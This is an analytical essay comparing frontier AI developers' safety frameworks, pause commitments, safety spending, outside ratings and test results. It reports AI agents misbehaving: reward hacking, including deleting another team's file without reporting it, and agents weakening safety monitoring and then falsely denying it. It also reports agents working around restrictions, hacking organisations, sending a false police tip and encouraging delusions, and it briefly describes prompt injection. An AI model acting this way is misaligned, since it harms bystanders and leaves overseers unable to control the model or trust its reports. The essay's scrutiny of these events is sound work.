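A framework names a danger, sets a capability threshold at which a model could contribute to it, describes how to test for that capability, and requires safeguards for any model that has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this to biological weapons. The danger is that terrorists without specialist training could make a known pathogen. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives meaningful help to people with a basic technical background, compared with the tools they had in 2021. To test this, OpenAI asks the model about each stage of an attack, from the first idea to the release of the agent, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. It tests a version that almost never refuses, to find out what the model can do even if the public version would decline. If the model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards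 against misuse and theft before releasing it.

A higher threshold, "Critical", covers models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI promises to stop developing such a model until it has worked out adequate safeguards. But it also expects to revise the framework before any model reaches that threshold, so the promise may change before it applies.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders can reject it, and a committee of the board can overrule the leaders. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), from a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, describes internal councils at Google that approve plans for responding to dangerous capabilities. The institute could not tell who sat on the leadership team that makes the decisions at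 Meta, and it found no oversight body in xAI's framework.

xAI's framework of August 2025 also limits what a model does, whatever it is capable of. The model should answer fewer than one in twenty forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. That is a loose limit if users can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting an answer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) notes that xAI also filters requests about biological and chemical weapons, but that its safeguards against loss of control do not correspond to the threshold it set for that risk. The threshold was that the model should lie less than half the time in a test of honesty.

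### Five frameworks compared

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, including the five in the table. "Threshold" means the framework sets a capability level at which the company must act.

| Risk | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google (April 2026) | Meta (April 2026) | xAI (August 2025) |
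|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Limit on answers |
| Cyberattack | None | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Named |
| Loss of control | Threshold | Mostly under research | Threshold | Added in this version | Limit on lying in a test |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | No separate category | None |
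| Manipulation | None | Removed in this version | Exploratory threshold | None | None |
| Mental health | None | None | None | None | None |
| Children | None | None | None | None | None |

The most surprising gap is that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyberattacks. It has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and for automated research. Williams and Freund note that hacking was never a formal category, only a capability that Anthropic was assessing, and that the February 2026 rewrite dropped even that. Two months later, in its best-known act of restraint, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, mainly because the model was so good at hacking. No threshold in the policy required Anthropic to do this.

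The *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not cover everything Anthropic checks. In a separate document written to comply with California's law, the company describes how it assesses cyberattack and nuclear threats. Its June 2026 proposals for legislation also list offensive cyber operations among four categories of catastrophic risk that developers should have to test for (Anthropic, 2026).

Companies that name the same danger may also set very different thresholds for it. For automated AI research, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it helps each of the company's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. One way to reach its Critical threshold is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the rate of progress, if automation could plausibly have caused it. If the computing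 power and efficiency behind new models normally grow ninefold a year, a doubled rate means two years' growth in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross this threshold if it only made up for a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company could therefore come to depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold. The policy's second test is whether models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost.

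The companies also promise different things at these levels. OpenAI would halt development at its Critical threshold. Anthropic would keep and analyse records of all its critical AI development work, test its models for bad behaviour, and have at least one outside expert review its Risk Report. On paper, OpenAI, the consumer-first company, has made the stricter promise about automated research, though it expects to revise that promise.

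### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, had four categories: cybersecurity, weapons, model autonomy and persuasion. At the highest level of persuasion, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. When OpenAI assessed GPT-4o in 2024, it rated the model medium risk for persuasion and low risk in the other three categories.

OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would deal with persuasion by other means, including its Model Spec (the public document describing how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework would cover only severe harm, which OpenAI defined as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing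 economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

A danger also has to pass five tests before OpenAI will track it:

- there is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm
- OpenAI can measure the capability
- the harm would be severe
- the harm would be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021
- the harm would be immediate or impossible to repair.

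OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for these criteria, so the companies were copying one another's safeguards and also one another's reasons for leaving risks out. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet the criteria, but did not say which one it failed. Propaganda is not new, and its effects on an election are hard to trace to one model.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected the critics' replies. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several policy institutes, objected that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to individuals such as children, even if it never killed thousands of people at once. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-made disinformation, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop risks just as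 their models approached them. But a safety researcher at another organisation said the change was reasonable because persuasion is vague and hard to test before release. Persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that talking to a chatbot led some people to doubt conspiracy theories they had believed.

The difficulty of testing for manipulation is a weaker excuse now. Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments in which researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a condition without AI, a model told to steer them, or a model not explicitly told to do so. Afterwards, the researchers measured what participants believed and did. The experiments measured both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for models that can systematically and substantially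 change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. But Google calls this threshold exploratory, and it has not solved the problem of predicting effects on a whole country from a few conversations.

OpenAI's written policies now cover manipulation again. A European Union code of practice always treats manipulation as a systemic risk, along with three others, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet such rules. The framework lists manipulation but sets no tiers for it, while it divides each of the other three risks into three tiers. OpenAI says its approach is still at an early stage and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring is sensible for influence campaigns, which OpenAI can detect and shut down, but it is less reassuring for a private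 conversation that gradually misleads one person.

Radsch's objection applies more widely, because OpenAI's tests also tend to exclude harm to mental health. Such harm may pass the severity test. Applying OpenAI's October 2025 percentages to today's users suggests that about 1.8 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT pushed one in a thousand of them into serious self-harm, that would be 1,800 people. Nobody knows the true proportion, and it may be far lower. But the harm would probably fail the last two tests, because despair has many causes that predate ChatGPT and OpenAI can fix a harmful product, even though it can't bring back someone who has died.

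The legal definition is even harder to meet in one respect. The *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe only if the harm arises from a single incident, so separate suicides would probably not qualify, however many there were.

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update ten days after removing persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but keeping it would probably not have stopped the release. The old tests measured whether a model could change people's minds, whereas the updated model agreed with users too readily. OpenAI also argued at the time that ordinary updates did not need the full set of tests unless they made a model significantly more capable. The framework did not list sycophancy, which illustrates Zvi Mowshowitz's broader criticism in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that it applies only to specific dangers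 OpenAI has named and can measure.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which had followed from a broader promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Its main reason for the change was that less careful companies would overtake it. That reason depends on the assumption that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes everyone else safer.

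A simple model shows how much safer. Suppose there are N developers and each adds a risk r of catastrophe. Anthropic's research and example lower every other developer's risk by s, but only while it keeps up with them. If it pauses, the total risk is roughly (N − 1)r. If it continues, the total is roughly r + (N − 1)(r − s). Continuing is safer only if

s > r / (N − 1).

With five developers and a risk of 1% each, Anthropic would have to reduce each rival's risk from 1% to below 0.75% to more than offset its own. It might do this, but it has not shown that it does. If competition from Anthropic makes the others hurry, it could even increase their risk.

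Anthropic gave other reasons that do not depend on this assumption. It had expected tests to show when a model crossed a threshold, but the results were often unclear. Governments had acted more slowly than it hoped. It might also eventually need some safeguards that no company could put in place alone. For example, the research organisation RAND says that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

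Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, if admitting it meant expensive safeguards or a pause. They also show that the promise was weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version, in October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

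Anthropic's current policy starts with weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones under certain conditions, whereas its earlier policy started with strong future safeguards and reserved the right to weaken them. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development or release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors with highly capable models have strong safeguards and it does not. "Highly capable" means that the model has crossed the threshold for automated research, so neither promise covers less advanced models, even one that could help someone make a biological weapon. For those weapons, Anthropic promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as its current ones.

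In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund point out that many people thought the pledge was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. They also think a pause would have warned the world much more convincingly than a report admitting high risk. Anthropic could have made other promises that did not depend on its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models.

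They still prefer an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep. Semafor quotes a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But a commitment of this kind is meant to be inflexible, because the company makes it in advance, expecting to be under pressure later. Anthropic was right that an unrealistic promise is of little use, but it replaced the promise with conditions that it will judge itself, often without knowing much about its competitors.

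OpenAI had made a similar allowance ten months earlier. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own, as long as it says so publicly, judges that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and remains more protective than that developer. The safety-first and consumer-first companies have both made some of their promises depend on what rivals do.

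Either company can stop without a written promise to do so. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it says in its current policy that it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer. OpenAI halted training of its strongest models in September 2026. The main advantage of a written threshold is that outsiders can rely on it in advance, which they can't do with decisions like these.

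### Where the rules on consumer harm are

Companies cover consumer harms in several other kinds of document. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a product. Anthropic says its Usage Policy and its research on social effects deal with concerns outside its framework. Google similarly has content policies for child safety, sexual content and medical information, and reserves its framework for newer risks from frontier models (Google, 2026). When developers release a model, they publish a system card with test results, which can include how the model responds to distressed users.

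Usage policies are better suited to misuse than to most consumer harm. If someone uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, the company can close the account and protect the victims. But a teenager who talks to a chatbot about suicide is the person at risk, and closing the account might make things worse. Rules for the model are more useful here because the company controls how the model replies.

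OpenAI's Model Spec contains rules of this kind, but they did not stop the company from releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Georgetown Law points out that the Model Spec already included instructions not to be sycophantic and to give constructive criticism of a user's ideas instead of praising everything. OpenAI had not made the release depend on the model following these instructions.

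With the release checks it added after the update, OpenAI treats consumer harm much more like it treats biological weapons. The remaining difference is that OpenAI hasn't published a level of sycophancy or bad mental health advice at which it must hold a model back. Outsiders can see some of the scores but can't tell whether OpenAI broke a rule by releasing the model.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Within firm boundaries set by OpenAI, models should normally treat a user's instructions as the clearest sign of what that person values. The company dropped much of its detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need judgment for situations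 that the instructions don't cover. This may well produce better conversations, since a chatbot that cares about a user should sometimes disagree with them even if no rule mentions the case. But it is harder to set a score that a model must reach for a broad value than for a specific instruction, so the new document is no closer to being a rule for when a model can be released.

A framework can stop a release more convincingly, though the company's leaders make the final decision in both cases. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that even this framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Its practical advantage is that it names the threshold and the people who review the evidence before anyone knows how popular the model will be. Companies could do the same for consumer harm.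 For example, a developer could promise not to release a chatbot that encouraged delusions in more than a stated share of test conversations, and let a committee outside the product team enforce the limit.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harm

The best direct test of whether talk of catastrophe distracts the public from the damage AI does now found no such effect. The complaint that it does is common, and the absence of consumer harm from these frameworks looks like evidence for it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms (such as bias), or emphasised its benefits.

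The participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. Reading headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence that people can worry about both, at least right after reading a few headlines. The sample was large, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed beforehand.

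A survey participant can give both dangers the highest score, but a company has to divide a limited staff between them. A developer with 50 people to test its models has to decide how many will study pathogens and how many will study conversations with lonely users. Its employees may also have joined because of one particular danger and then work on it for years. The survey measured neither budgets nor staff, so it does not settle the question for companies.

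Evidence from the companies is mixed. In April 2025, OpenAI was much better prepared for bioweapons than for sycophancy, as the complaint would predict. But Anthropic's early test for sycophancy came from research on loss of control, so work on distant dangers can help with present ones. Companies that said little about catastrophe were not reliably better at protecting users. Character.AI had hardly any catastrophic risk to distract it, and Meta's staff approved rules that let chatbots have romantic conversations with children. Commercial pressure explains these failures better than excessive worry about human extinction.

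The boundary between the two kinds of work may also be weakening. When Sam Altman announced a search for a new head of preparedness in December 2025, he mentioned models' effect on mental health alongside their growing skill at hacking, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused ‘Head of Preparedness’* (2025). The job is to run the framework, which still has no mental health category. A fair test of crowding out would be whether the number of people working on consumer harm fell, or grew more slowly, after a company expanded its work on catastrophe. The policies don't provide this evidence, since a company may leave a risk out of one document only because another team deals with it.

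Companies also overlook some harms that are not consumer harms. Chakravorti, a business school dean at Tufts University, compared Anthropic's prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled in collaboration with Oxfam. The register draws on investigations, court cases, press reports and technical studies, ranks harms by severity, and records who bore them and whether a remedy is ready. The prospectus has about 240,000 words, of which 69,800 describe risks. It covers catastrophe, job losses, rogue agents and the concentration of power, and Nolan also found warnings about malware, phishing and biological misuse. But it mentions overreliance on AI only once, in passing, and does not mention the loss of skills among people who depend on AI.

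Chakravorti's examples include a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, a Polish doctor whose skills declined, and a Kenyan worker who had the traumatic job of labelling toxic content. These harms are real, but they are weak evidence that Anthropic concealed something. The Dutch case predates Claude, and the Kenyan work was for OpenAI. A prospectus is also supposed to tell investors how they might lose money, so it will leave out many harms to other people. His point about overreliance is stronger because Anthropic sells agents that do office work and admits in the prospectus that human oversight can fail under pressure to be productive.

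He proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", since Delaware law already requires public benefit corporations to report on how they have served the people they affect. To cover overreliance in this statement, Anthropic would have to explain who checks the AI's work and whether those people have enough time, records and authority to overrule it.

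## What companies spend on safety, and how their models behave

Anthropic and OpenAI behave more alike than their positioning suggests. Neither publishes a safety budget, and both held back models in 2026 over safety concerns. In independent tests, their newest agents cheat far less often than most rivals' agents. Anthropic scores slightly better in ratings of company policies and procedures, while OpenAI does better in the most recent test of agents.

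### Why there are no budgets to compare

A developer invests in safety when it pays people to work on it, gives them computing power, funds outside research or runs safeguards on a product. It also invests in safety when it gives up revenue by delaying or restricting a model, but its accounts don't show the sales it lost.

Much of the rest is hard to separate from ordinary business. Guarding a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) against theft keeps them from both terrorists and competitors. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Suppose a company has 3,000 technical staff, of whom 150 study how to keep AI under control, 300 work on security, and 600 spend half their time making products more reliable. It could truthfully say that 5%, 15% or 25% of its technical effort goes on safety, depending on which groups it counts.

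Developers have not agreed on a definition of safety spending, and they mostly avoid giving figures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing risks and informing the public about them, but he did not say what fraction. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but that total covers every kind of work, including serving customers.

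The few figures that exist measure different things. Dario Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that the classifiers Anthropic uses against biological weapons came close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. That figure covers one safeguard and excludes research. For OpenAI, the best-known staff figure comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at OpenAI working on the long-term risks of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. OpenAI had many other people working on safety in a broader sense, so comparing his figure with Anthropic's 5% doesn't show which company spends more.

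Anthropic now plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). Without the size of the team or the company, this figure shows only the direction of change. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have roughly the same access to the company as its employees. They could check a safety budget if the company were willing to define one.

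### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the most specific spending promise of any frontier developer, and by most accounts did not keep it. In July 2023 it set up a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, which it hoped to do within four years. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over that period.

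The promise amounted to less than a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, because it covered only what the company had secured by July 2023. For example, suppose OpenAI had 100 units a year then, tripled its capacity every year, and spread the promised 20 units evenly over four years. The team would get 5 units a year, which would be 5% of the company's capacity in the first year and less than 0.2% in the fourth. OpenAI never published its own calculation, so outsiders had no agreed way to check whether it was keeping the promise.

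Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, the week OpenAI announced GPT-4o, and the company broke up the team, spreading the remaining staff across its other research teams. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down requests for chips and that the team's allocation never came close to 20%. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he continued similar work.

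Leike's complaint fits the idea that a popular consumer product draws resources away from long-term safety research. But all developers are short of chips, and serving paying businesses takes chips too. OpenAI's record is worse partly because it made a promise that people could test, whereas Anthropic has never promised a set percentage of its computing power to safety research.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

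In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of making a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what its makers intend. He wrote that no incident prompted the decision, and that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

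Anthropic's prospectus helps show what a delay might cost. Models that Anthropic had released within the previous six months earned over 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so its income depends on a steady supply of new ones. Revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Suppose new models caused all of that growth, and a six-week delay moved every later sale back by six weeks. If growth continued at the same rate, revenue at any later date would be lower by

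1 − 1.45^(−6/13) ≈ 16%,

since a quarter has 13 weeks. On a quarter the size of the third, that is about $2.6 billion. The real cost is probably lower, because some growth comes from customers finding new uses for existing models, and Anthropic may make up some of the time. It could be higher if customers leave for a rival and stay there.

Anthropic can afford the loss in this example, which would be about 2% of its cash on hand, which Mowshowitz puts at $131 billion. Investors didn't seem worried either. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. They had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, so the rise may have had other causes, but it is some evidence that the market didn't see the delay as an expensive sacrifice.

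The benefit of the delay is more doubtful. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or 5–7% of its length, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic is continuing its other research. Its staff can keep improving their methods, data and existing models while they wait, and the January run can use what they learn.

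The delay could still be worthwhile, because Anthropic's main stated reasons for it were better security and alignment. Two days' postponement would be a small benefit, but six weeks of work could matter a great deal if it stopped a foreign government from stealing the model. Nobody outside the company can yet say how much the work achieved. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how outsiders could tell the delay from an ordinary training cycle, in which a company finishes one group of models and refines them for a while before starting the next. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, which is plausible, though it would be better if people didn't have to rely on that.

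Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland expects this to have more effect than the six-week delay. If Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI was taking over more of AI research, he estimates that it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five.

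Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much less impressed. He had previously compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks slowing to 85 km/h is a more accurate comparison. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach extremely dangerous capabilities, in which case the waiting periods would add up to only 12 weeks.

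Amodei answers the general charge in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees only in part. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. A month before the delay, he had read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, but Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own.

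### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI also delayed work over safety in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that in September the company cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, the following month. *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) says the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its permissions and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

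This is some of the best evidence of a safety test changing a company's decision. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update because users liked it, despite its testers' doubts. By September 2026 it was willing to shelve a new flagship over poor results. The cases aren't perfectly comparable, since testers' impressions of a chatbot's tone are easier to dismiss than a measured rise in deception. By the second decision, the public had also been hearing about OpenAI's runaway agents for two months.

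OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned for a new flagship. According to Deutscher, Altman and Brockman have also written that OpenAI took a step similar to Anthropic's with its next flagship. The two companies therefore gave up comparable amounts of time in the autumn. The clearest difference is that Anthropic describes its November delay as purely precautionary, while OpenAI's earlier delays followed an incident or a failed test.

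After earlier temporary slowdowns, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that they were a good first step, but that companies needed predictable slowdowns that others could verify, and serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 people at frontier developers expressed a similar worry, writing that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

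### Ratings of the companies

Ratings by outside organisations allow broader comparisons, though they mostly cover what companies disclose and promise. For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, governance and plans for controlling extremely capable AI. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, while Google DeepMind got a C and Meta and xAI got a D. Anthropic and OpenAI have both warned about the danger of losing control of superintelligence, but no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent this.

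SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well companies identify, analyse, reduce and oversee risks. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and considered all five scores weak. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and dropped its promise to pause, so its score might be different now.

The last column of the table gives the percentage of runs in which each company's agent cheated in a December 2026 test by Gray Swan, a security company. Lower is better in that column only.

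| Company | AI Safety Index (December 2025) | SaferAI (July 2025) | Gray Swan cheating rate (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | C | 20% | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| Meta | D | 22% | – |
| xAI | D | 18% | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is small in both ratings and could easily disappear if the raters weighted their criteria slightly differently. Weighting is much less likely to explain the gap between these two companies and xAI. A company that tests carefully but publishes little will also score worse than an equally careful company that publishes everything. This helps Anthropic, since explaining its safety work is part of its positioning.

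### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan tests how AI models behave. When a developer trains an agent by rewarding success, the agent may learn to get the reward without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. Faisal (2026) describes one case in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in shared storage, and the agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

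Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests each model for cheating in 25 scenarios across 11 computer environments and repeats each variant five times. A run counts as cheating if the agent tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it shouldn't. The tracker averages the results and keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least.

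The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and Claude Fable 5.2's 4.1% is less certain than it looks. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. If the uncertainty for Claude Fable 5.2 is similar, that model may cheat only slightly more often than GPT-6.2 Astra. But chance can't explain why Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its runs.

Models from the same company also differ widely. The slightly older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate of any model in the test. Neither company changed its positioning between these models, so the differences must come from something else, such as how each model was built and how much time its developers spent reducing the cheating.

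A low score on cheating doesn't guarantee good conduct in other areas, so a company could truthfully advertise whichever results suit it. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. On another Gray Swan test, a single attempt to trick GPT-6.2 Astra into helping with biological weapons worked 2.9% of the time, compared with 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

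Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. There is no sign that these sales affected the results. It matters more whether cheating on small tasks predicts worse behaviour on important ones. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the view that it does. Anthropic researchers found some support for this in August 2026, when models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. The Hugging Face break-in was a real example, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company while trying to get a better score on a hacking test.

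### How chatbots treat people in distress

Independent tests of consumer harm are fewer and older, and they don't clearly favour either company. *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain et al., 2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on 30 questions about suicide, each asked 100 times. Thirteen clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly. None of the chatbots directly answered the highest-risk questions, but all three handled intermediate-risk questions inconsistently. Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's, while Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's.

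In the study, the safety-first company's model was not the most cautious one. This doesn't necessarily make Claude worse or Gemini better, because a direct answer about how common suicide is may be useful, and a chatbot that refuses to discuss the subject at all may leave someone without help. The study used single questions, so it can't show whether safeguards weaken over a long conversation.

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, which competitors rarely do. Anthropic's researchers simulated users with delusional beliefs and found that nearly all the models from both companies sometimes encouraged those beliefs. The worst cases were especially common with Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. OpenAI's o3, a model built mainly for reasoning, did better. Anthropic's criticism of its own model is more believable than most such results, because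 companies have more reason to find fault with a rival's models than with their own.

In November 2025 Common Sense Media concluded that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI were all unsafe for teenagers who wanted mental health support. Anthropic does not allow under-18s to use Claude.ai, which should reduce the number of teenagers at risk, though some will lie about their age. OpenAI and Anthropic have both replaced all their models in these studies, and OpenAI says its newer ones handle distress much better. Gray Swan's tracker now tests for sycophancy, on which Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0%, and for "dark patterns", or manipulative design, on which it scored 30.7%. Results like these for every new chatbot would be much better evidence than its maker's positioning.

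Total consumer harm also depends on the number of users. ChatGPT has many more users than Claude, so OpenAI's models would have to harm a smaller share of their users than Anthropic's for the total to be the same.

### When agents act on their own

Both companies admitted in autumn 2026 that their agents had done things nobody had asked for. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June. On 20 October it described two more recent ones, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might just be excessive persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

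On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. On 18 July, for example, a Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police about a murder investigation. The police marked it as spam and later called the two months it took to detect and report the problem "unacceptable". According to ABC News, Anthropic had earlier announced that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Anthropic described the overall impact of the actions in its October report as minimal, and cut off live internet access for all its internal tests.

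Counting these cases would be a poor way to compare the companies. A company can publish an incident only if it first notices it and then decides to tell people. If N incidents occur, the company detects a share d of them, and it publishes a share p of those it detects, the public hears about

N × d × p.

Better monitoring and more honest reporting can make a company look worse. A company that has 100 incidents, detects 60% of them and publishes half of those it detects will report 30. A company that has 300 incidents, detects 20% and publishes a quarter of those it detects will report 15. The second company looks twice as safe, although it has three times as many incidents.

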